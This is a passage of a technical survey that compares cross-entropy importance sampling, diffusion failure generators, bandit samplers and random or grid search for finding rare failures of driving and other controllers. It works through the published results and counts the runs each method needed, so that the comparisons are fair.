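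The likelihood ratio of a run is the product, over its time steps, of the disturbance's base probability divided by the probability the sampler gave it. The probabilities of the simulated system's responses cancel out, so the tester does not need to know them. The refit maximises the same weighted sum as before, with the elite runs chosen by a falling threshold. It uses gradient descent because a neural network has no closed-form update.

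Corso and colleagues also tried a second version, which learns the chance of failure after each possible disturbance and builds the sampler from that. If the system responds predictably to each disturbance, the ideal rule is

sampling probability = base probability × (chance of failure after this disturbance / average chance of failure from this state)

Suppose a hard push has a base probability of 1.6%. From the current state the average chance of failure is 0.1%, but after a hard push it is 3%. The ideal sampler would choose the push 48% of the time.

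They tested both versions on a pole that a controller must balance for 20 time steps against random pushes. The controller follows a simple written rule, not a learned one. The pole can fall left or right, which gives two failure regions, and it falls in about 2 of 100,000 runs. Each method used 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repeats, with one, two or four samplers working together. The table shows the average error:

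| Method | Five possible pushes: 1, 2, 4 samplers | Continuous pushes: 1, 2, 4 samplers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 51%, 62%, 52% | 52%, 25%, 34% |
| Step-by-step, trained on whole runs | 22%, 18%, 11% | 51%, 10%, 14% |
| Step-by-step, with learned failure chances | 43%, 35%, 37% | 56%, 30%, 34% |

In a direct comparison, the step-by-step sampler trained on whole runs did best in nearly every setting. The exception was the setting with a single sampler and continuous pushes, where it did no better than the cross-entropy method. Both methods underestimated the failure probability by about half because they tended to find failures on only one side. The step-by-step sampler's ten estimates were wrong by similar amounts, with a standard deviation of only two percentage points. With two samplers, each specialised in one side and the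 error fell to 10%.

The step-by-step approach failed in early trials when each disturbance consisted of many numbers, as it would in traffic with many cars. The 2024 work on state-dependent importance sampling proposals continues this line of research.

### Several regions and many parameters

Among recent methods, subset adaptive importance sampling stays closest to the cross-entropy method. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, designed it to keep several failure regions in view as the number of parameters grows. It maintains several bell curves, and each draws the same number of runs. In every round it does the following:

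1. Each bell curve selects its own elite runs, so a curve near the easiest region cannot crowd out the others.
2. The pooled elite runs set the next threshold.
3. Each selected run goes to the bell curve most likely to have produced it.
4. Each curve refits to its own runs by the cross-entropy update, with likelihood ratios computed against the whole mixture.

Two safeguards stabilise the refit. If a few runs dominate, the method raises all weights to a power below 1, which is about 0.73 in the first round and moves towards 1 in later rounds. In the first round, a run with 1,000 times the weight of another then counts only about 156 times as much. The method also blends each new covariance matrix with the previous one and with one that has equal variance in every direction. The final estimate can optionally reuse the runs from all rounds.

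One test had two parameters, four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000. With four bell curves and 200 runs from each per round, the typical error was 4.5%. An existing mixture version of the cross-entropy method had an error of about 450% in the same setting, and it covered only two of the four regions in an illustrated run.

Another test used up to 100 parameters. Failure depended only on their sum, and its true probability was 2.33 in 10,000. At 80 parameters, the new method's estimates averaged 2.13 in 10,000 with a spread of 6.5%, while the cross-entropy mixture's estimates averaged 4.83 in 10,000 with a spread of 62%.

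The second result is less impressive given that it took roughly 120,000 runs (five bell curves with 3,000 runs each, over seven to nine rounds). The same number of naive runs would give a relative error of about 19%, so the new method reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about eight or nine. On a similar sum problem with 100 parameters and a failure probability of 1.35 in 1,000, El Masri and colleagues got an error of 4.4% from about 8,000 runs by fitting the variance in only one direction.

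The title mentions both many regions and many parameters, but no test problem has both. The problems with several regions have two parameters, and the problem with up to 100 parameters has one region. All the test problems are formulas, so how the method would perform on a learned controller is still unknown.

### Generating failures with diffusion models

Before 2025, researchers had also built several failure generators using diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, increasing amounts of random noise are added to examples, and the model learns to remove the noise step by step. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new example. It can represent complicated patterns with many peaks, which a bell curve cannot.

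*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* uses a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a car at a four-way crossing misjudge another vehicle's position and speed. The model generates four errors at each of 23 time steps, or 92 numbers in all. It also takes the starting positions and speeds as input, so the tester can generate failures for a particular traffic situation. An earlier diffusion sampler, DiFS, assumed a fixed starting state.

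The training loop resembles a cross-entropy search. The model generates a batch of sensor errors, the simulator scores them, and the model retrains on the runs in the lowest tenth of the scores, plus any earlier runs that score as low. The model generates the next batch to target even lower scores. Unlike some other diffusion generators for driving, the model needs no recorded crashes.

Unlike the estimation form of the cross-entropy method, the published loop doesn't use likelihood ratios. As in the optimisation form, failures that are easy to generate can therefore become more common in the model than in real use. A diffusion model also doesn't directly give the density of each sample, which the tester would need to correct this bias. It is better suited to finding varied failures than to estimating the probability of failure.

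To have something to compare the model with, the researchers ran naive Monte Carlo on a computer cluster for three weeks. The failure rate depended heavily on where the other vehicle came from:

| Other vehicle comes from | Naive runs | Failures found | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92.5 |
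| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 |

This makes it possible to check how much of the real variety of failures the model covers, which most tests do not allow. The paper reports realistic and varied failures in many situations, with far fewer wasted runs than naive Monte Carlo. However, the tested car follows a fixed written rule for keeping its distance, so the experiment does not test a learned driving policy.

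*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses such a generator to help a car plan more safely. When a single model covered all four directions, failures from the north soon dominated its training data, and it missed failures from the other directions. The researchers solved this by training a separate model for each direction.

Like a cross-entropy search, a flexible generator can therefore miss failure regions because it trains on the failures it finds most easily. Splitting the problem worked here because the four directions were known in advance. It would not help with a kind of failure that nobody had thought to separate.

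### What each method needs and returns

All of these methods need a simulator that a tester can run many times. The table lists what else they require:

| Method | What it needs from the simulator or developer | What it returns | Direct test against the cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | A graded score; the base density for estimation | Failures, a fitted distribution and an estimate of p | – |
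| Adaptive multilevel splitting | A graded score, the base density and reruns of slightly changed scenarios | A population of failures and an estimate of p | None in the openpilot test |
| Neural bridge sampling | As for splitting, plus gradients of the score or a model that supplies them | Failures, an estimate of p and a trained flow | None |
| Learned failure predictor | Pass or fail for each run, plus failure records from earlier versions | Failures, an estimate of p and a ranking of starting conditions | None |
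| Step-by-step disturbances | A graded score, the state at each time step and control over each disturbance | Failures, an estimate of p and a disturbance policy | Better in most settings, on a rule-based pole balancer |
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | A graded score and the base density | Failures, several fitted bell curves and an estimate of p | Better than a mixture version in most tests, on formulas only |
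| Diffusion sampler | A graded score, the starting state and control over the sensor errors | New failures for a given starting state, but no estimate of p | Compared on a rule-based car |

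## Does it find more failures than random or grid search?

Random search already beats grid search on many problems, so it is the most important comparison. Whether the cross-entropy method beats random search depends on how we count the runs. In a large driving test, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo. But when we include the runs it used to learn where to sample, naive Monte Carlo gives more precise estimates for one of the two driving policies.

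### What a fair comparison counts

The cross-entropy method uses its early batches of runs to learn a sampler, and those runs take as much computation as the later ones. In a fair test, random search gets the same total number of runs, including any the tester used to choose the elite fraction or batch size, since random search has almost nothing to tune.

Published comparisons do not always give each method the same number of runs. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) compares its own search tool with CMA-ES, a relative of the cross-entropy method that also refits a normal distribution to the best runs of each batch. The tool was limited to 500 runs, but CMA-ES had no limit. On a mountain car with a trained controller, CMA-ES reached a violation rate of 86.9% with 4,788 runs, and the tool reached 83.2% with 500. The paper presents this as nearly the same result with about a tenth of the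 runs, but CMA-ES might have done about as well if it had been stopped at 500. The comparison also leaves out random search, so both rates may be high partly because violations are easy to find in this system.

A single trial can also mislead. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs on a model of an automatic gearbox. Each search was allowed 2,500 runs, and only 12 found a violation. The searches therefore used at most about 10,400 runs per success, so random search would do better if more than 1 in 10,400 random inputs violated the requirement. When they added a second condition that changed the score but not the violating input, none of the 50 searches succeeded.

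Finding "more failures" can also mean finding the first failure sooner, finding a larger number or a greater variety, or estimating the failure probability more precisely. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures some of these separately, comparing the paper's own tool, Synthify, with an established one, PSY-TaLiRo, on eight systems with trained neural controllers. Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher, it found a first violation 12.8 times faster, and its violations covered 137.7% more of the individual requirements. Synthify saves time by searching with a program that imitates the neural network but takes less compute, so it does not necessarily need fewer runs of the real controller. This comparison has no random baseline either.

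### A grid of 729 runs

Suppose a tester varies six parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Only two of them affect whether the controller fails, and it fails when their values fall inside a certain square with sides of 0.1. A grid with three values per parameter takes 3⁶ = 729 runs, but it tests only nine different pairs of values for the two parameters that matter, each 81 times.

If the square is equally likely to be anywhere inside the space, a grid with three values per parameter has at most an 11% chance of hitting it. The square's left edge lies between 0 and 0.9, and each grid value is inside the square for at most 0.1 of that range. The chance that one of the three values falls inside is therefore at most 1/3, and the chance for both parameters together is at most 1/9. This is slightly more than nine times the square's 1% area because the square cannot extend outside the space.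 To reach 11%, the tester has to place the values away from the edges, for instance at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. With the lowest, middle and highest values, the chance is only about 1%.

Each random run has a 1% chance of landing in the square, so 729 of them all miss it with probability 0.99⁷²⁹, or 0.07%.

The average number of failures does not show this difference. With the better placement, the grid finds nine failures on average and random search finds about seven. But the grid's average comes from one search in nine that finds 81 failures, all with the same pair of values, while the other eight find none.

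*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) makes the general argument for random search over grid search, applied to choosing the settings of machine-learning programs. Usually only a few settings matter much, but which ones matter differs between tasks, so the others can't be left out in advance. A grid repeats the same few values of the important settings, while random search tries a new value every time. Halton sampling has the same advantage over a grid.

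### When a grid is still the better choice

A grid works well if the failure region is wide in every parameter. Suppose the region again fills 1% of the space but is a six-dimensional cube. Its sides are then 0.46 long, because 0.46⁶ is about 0.01. Neighbouring grid values (1/6, 1/2 and 5/6) are only 1/3 apart, so at least one run must land in the cube. Random search would almost certainly hit it too.

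Grid search also works well when there are only a few discrete conditions to test. With three kinds of weather, three road types and three times of day, a grid covers all 27 combinations in 27 runs. Random search needs about 105 runs on average to see every combination at least once.

Failures at extreme values are another reason to use a coarse grid. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes a falsification tool called Breach that first tests up to 64 corners of the input space, where every parameter has its lowest or highest value. With six parameters, that covers every corner. Breach then adds Halton points until it has made 100 runs, and only then starts a guided search from the most promising points.

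Random search can be enough when failures are common. If 1% of random runs fail, it finds its first failure after 100 runs on average, which may be before a cross-entropy search has finished its first batch. The cross-entropy method is more useful when failures are much rarer.

### Two driving policies on the highway

The highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues had such rare failures, and they put its search space at about 500 dimensions. To keep the likelihood ratios manageable, they limited how much the sampler could change. Starting positions, headings and speeds followed beta distributions, which are humped curves on a fixed interval, and the two numbers that set each curve's shape had to stay between 1.5 and 7. The mean of each neural-network weight could move by at most 0.01. The weights' covariance matrix stayed fixed, so the search never had to estimate it, which is the step that failed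 in the high-dimensional tests of El Masri and colleagues.

Even within these limits, the sampler learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind it 20% faster. The variance of the starting conditions fell by half.

For the lidar policy, the search took 100 batches of 5,000 runs, with an elite fraction of 0.01. O'Kelly and colleagues then drew 100,000 runs from the learned sampler. They report 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as with naive sampling. The table gives failures per million runs with their standard errors. The last column is calculated, using the fact that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

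| Threshold | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Naive, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs after the search | Error of naive with 600,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 | 11.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 | 47 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 | 56 |

With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy method is more precise than naive sampling at the three lower thresholds and about equally precise at 0.20 seconds. But the cross-entropy estimates required 600,000 runs in total, because the search took another 500,000. Naive sampling with 600,000 runs would have had a smaller error than the cross-entropy method at every threshold, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

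The comparison is closer for collecting failures. If we count only the final 100,000 runs, the sampler must produce more than six times as many failures per run as naive sampling to beat 600,000 naive runs, and the reported ratios range from 3 to 10. This count understates the sampler's total, because the 500,000 search runs must also have contained failures, which a developer would keep. O'Kelly and colleagues do not report how many.

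The camera policy took about 15 times as long to simulate, so they used a much shorter search of 20 batches of 1,000 runs, followed by 50,000 final runs. At the best threshold, the sampler produced 18 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling. (The caption of the published table names the lidar policy, but the text makes clear that these are the camera results.) Here the figures are failures per 100,000 runs:

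| Threshold | Naive, 50,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs after the search | Error of naive with 70,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.23 s | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 s | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 9.6 |

When each method uses a total of 70,000 runs, the cross-entropy method has a smaller error than naive sampling at three of the four thresholds. The exception is 0.25 seconds, where naive sampling has the smaller error.

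The length of the search probably explains most of the difference between the two policies. If 20,000 search runs had produced an equally good sampler for the lidar policy, the total would have been 120,000 runs, and the cross-entropy method would have been more precise at three of four thresholds there too. O'Kelly and colleagues saw similar behaviour on the camera policy with batches as small as 100, which suggests even 20,000 search runs may have been more than they needed.

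### Are the low estimates a warning?

All four cross-entropy estimates for the camera policy are 33% to 56% lower than the naive ones. A sampler that misses part of the failure region would produce this pattern, and its error bars would not reflect the missed part.

The four results are not independent, however, because every run that fails at 0.22 seconds also fails at the three higher thresholds. One unlucky sample therefore affects all four rows. Three of the gaps are 1.1 to 1.3 times their combined standard error, which chance could easily produce. The gap at 0.24 seconds is about 2.5 times its combined standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation, although the largest of four gaps is more likely to be this big by chance than a single gap would be.

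The 1.3 million naive runs of the lidar policy provide a better reference. The cross-entropy estimate is higher than the naive estimate at 0.14 seconds and lower at the other three thresholds, and the gap at 0.19 seconds is again about 2.5 standard errors. Some underestimation therefore seems likely, but these data do not establish it. Another 100,000 naive runs of the camera policy would nearly settle the question at 0.24 seconds, because they would contain about 43 failures if the naive estimate is right and about 19 if the cross-entropy estimate is right.

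Which estimate is correct also affects how we judge precision, because a method that misses failures tends to give a smaller error as well as a smaller estimate. At 0.22 seconds, the cross-entropy error is 31% of its own estimate, and the error from 70,000 naive runs is 34% of theirs, which is hardly worse. But if the cross-entropy estimate is correct, the naive error is 49% of the true value, and the cross-entropy method has a real advantage in precision.

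### Can testers spread the cost of the search?

O'Kelly and colleagues chose the elite fraction on the fast lidar policy and reused it for the camera policy without further tuning. But they learned a new sampler for the camera policy, so their work doesn't support the argument that a tester needs to run the search only once. Tuning also required simulation runs. If each elite fraction they tried took a full search, each added another 500,000 runs.

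A tester can also keep drawing from a learned sampler. At 0.15 seconds, each run from the lidar sampler was equivalent to about 3.6 naive runs, so the runs saved would have offset those used in the search after roughly 190,000 final runs. At 0.14 seconds, each run was equivalent to only about 1.6 naive runs, and offsetting the search would take some 870,000 final runs. At 0.20 seconds, each run was equivalent to slightly less than one naive run, so the search would never be offset.

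Using an old sampler on a new version of the controller is riskier. If retraining has changed which scenarios cause failures, the sampler will concentrate on scenarios that the new controller handles well. It works better as a quick check for old faults than as the only test.

### Thirty minutes per scenario

Giving each method the same amount of time also takes into account the time spent learning. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) used seven scenarios based on a US government list of common pre-crash situations. In one, an oncoming car turns left across the tested car's path, and in another, a pedestrian steps into the road unexpectedly. Each search had 30 minutes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and each run lasted at most about 30 simulated seconds. A run failed if the centre of another vehicle came within 5 m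 of the tested car's centre.

The cross-entropy sampler found the most failures, a new "bandit" sampler found slightly fewer, and Halton sampling found the fewest. Viswanadha and colleagues judged from plots of the sampled points that only the bandit sampler combined many failures with a good spread. They give no numerical measure of spread and report no repeated trials, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

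The definition of failure also makes the counts hard to interpret. Two cars side by side in 3.5 m lanes have centres less than 5 m apart, so an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre could count as a failure. Three of the seven scenarios involve one car changing lanes to pass another. The paper also does not describe the tested car's controller as learned.

In the same experiments, running five simulations at once increased the number of runs without needing a better sampler, producing between 2.7 and 5 times as many in 30 minutes, averaged over Halton and cross-entropy sampling. Parallel computing helps random search at least as much as guided search, because random runs don't depend on earlier results.

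### How the bandit sampler chooses

The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but can find it only by trying them all.

The sampler divides each parameter's range into equal intervals, as VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler does, and treats each interval as a slot machine. It first tries every interval once. After t runs, it gives interval j the value

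Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ)

where μⱼ is the share of runs in that interval that failed and Tⱼ is the number of runs there so far. The next run uses the interval with the highest value. The first term favours intervals that have produced failures, and the second favours those that the search has seldom tried.

For example, suppose a parameter has two intervals, one with 90 runs, half of them failures, and the other with ten runs and no failures. The first interval's value is 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 and the second's is 0 + 0.96 = 0.96, so the sampler tries the second again. If four more runs there pass, its value drops to 0.81 and the sampler returns to the first. Because ln t keeps growing, the sampler eventually returns to every interval, whereas an ordinary cross-entropy refit would keep lowering the second interval's probability.

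The rule only counts failures, so it does not need a graded score. But until the first failure it has no basis for favoring any interval, so it spreads its runs evenly. Like VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, it also treats each parameter separately, so it cannot represent dependence between parameters.

Viswanadha and colleagues also tested a crossing with five other cars and a separate distance requirement for each. With an order of priority among the requirements and five simulations in parallel, the bandit sampler found a run that violated all five. Without the order of priority, it found one that violated four. For the cross-entropy sampler, they merged the requirements into one, so that a run counted as a failure only if it violated all five. That sampler found no failures, which would be expected if VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler learns only from failures, as its code suggests. The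 bandit sampler had an easier task because it received credit for runs that violated only some of the requirements.

### Random search in the falsification competition

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos reported in 2012 that the cross-entropy method had an advantage over other optimisers on non-learned systems. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition gives more recent evidence of how strong random search is. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compare eight falsification tools and include uniform random sampling as a baseline. The rules called for ten trials per requirement, each limited to 1,500 runs. The report does not describe any of the eight tools as using the cross-entropy method, though one, ForeSee, uses CMA-ES.

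Random sampling did well in the part of the competition that fixes the format of the inputs. On 22 of the requirements there, it found a violation in all ten trials for 15, in some trials for three, and in none for four. For ten of the 15, it needed fewer than 100 runs on average. By the standard Ernst and colleagues applied to Breach in 2021, a violation found consistently within 100 runs suggests an easy problem, so almost half of the 22 requirements are of little use for evaluating guided search.

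Random sampling beat some guided tools on a harder problem. One gearbox requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after 472 runs on average. ARIsTEO, which searches a fast approximation of the system, succeeded in four trials, and a tool using Bayesian optimisation succeeded in six. ForeSee succeeded in all ten, after 252 runs on average.

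On another gearbox requirement, that the speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds, random sampling never found a violation. ForeSee succeeded in eight trials. GLLMPro, which uses a large language model to propose inputs, succeeded on its first run every time. The obvious input to try is full throttle with no braking, and a coarse grid would include that corner of the input space too.

The published averages can mislead because they leave out unsuccessful trials. In one test with five cars following each other, a tool called ATheNA succeeded in three trials and random sampling in six. In those successful trials, ATheNA averaged 47 runs and random sampling 397, a roughly eightfold difference. But if each unsuccessful trial used its full 1,500 runs, ATheNA needed about 3,500 runs per success and random sampling about 1,400.

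The run counts leave out some of the work of setting up the tools. ATheNA's developers studied how the model worked and then wrote an extra score by hand for each requirement, and the developers of another tool, FlexiFal, chose some settings by trial and error. Khandait and colleagues say that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others.

### Learned controllers with a random baseline

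One of the competition's systems uses a neural network to hold a magnet at a chosen height above an electromagnet. Soon after each change of target, the network must bring the magnet close to the new height. With the fixed input format, random sampling found a violation of this requirement in all ten trials, after an average of 277 runs. Five guided tools also succeeded in every trial, with averages between 53 and 158 runs. Guidance therefore reduced the number of runs by about 40% to 80%, which is useful but much less than the gains reported for very rare failures.

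When participants could choose their own input format, the order reversed. Random sampling needed 39 runs on average, while the three guided tools that succeeded in every trial needed 73, 198 and 367. The tools may have searched different input spaces, so this does not show that guidance did harm, but it suggests that the input format can matter more than the search method. Random sampling needed 277 runs in one format and 39 in the other, so failures were about seven times as common in the second.

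A stricter requirement for the magnet constrained the shape of its movement after a change of target. Random sampling found a violation in eight of ten trials, three guided tools found one in all ten, and another guided tool found none. For a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next, neither random sampling nor any guided tool with reported results found a violation.

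The studies by Uesato and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues also used random baselines for learned controllers. Neither tested the cross-entropy method, so the highway test remains the most detailed comparison of that method with random sampling on learned controllers.
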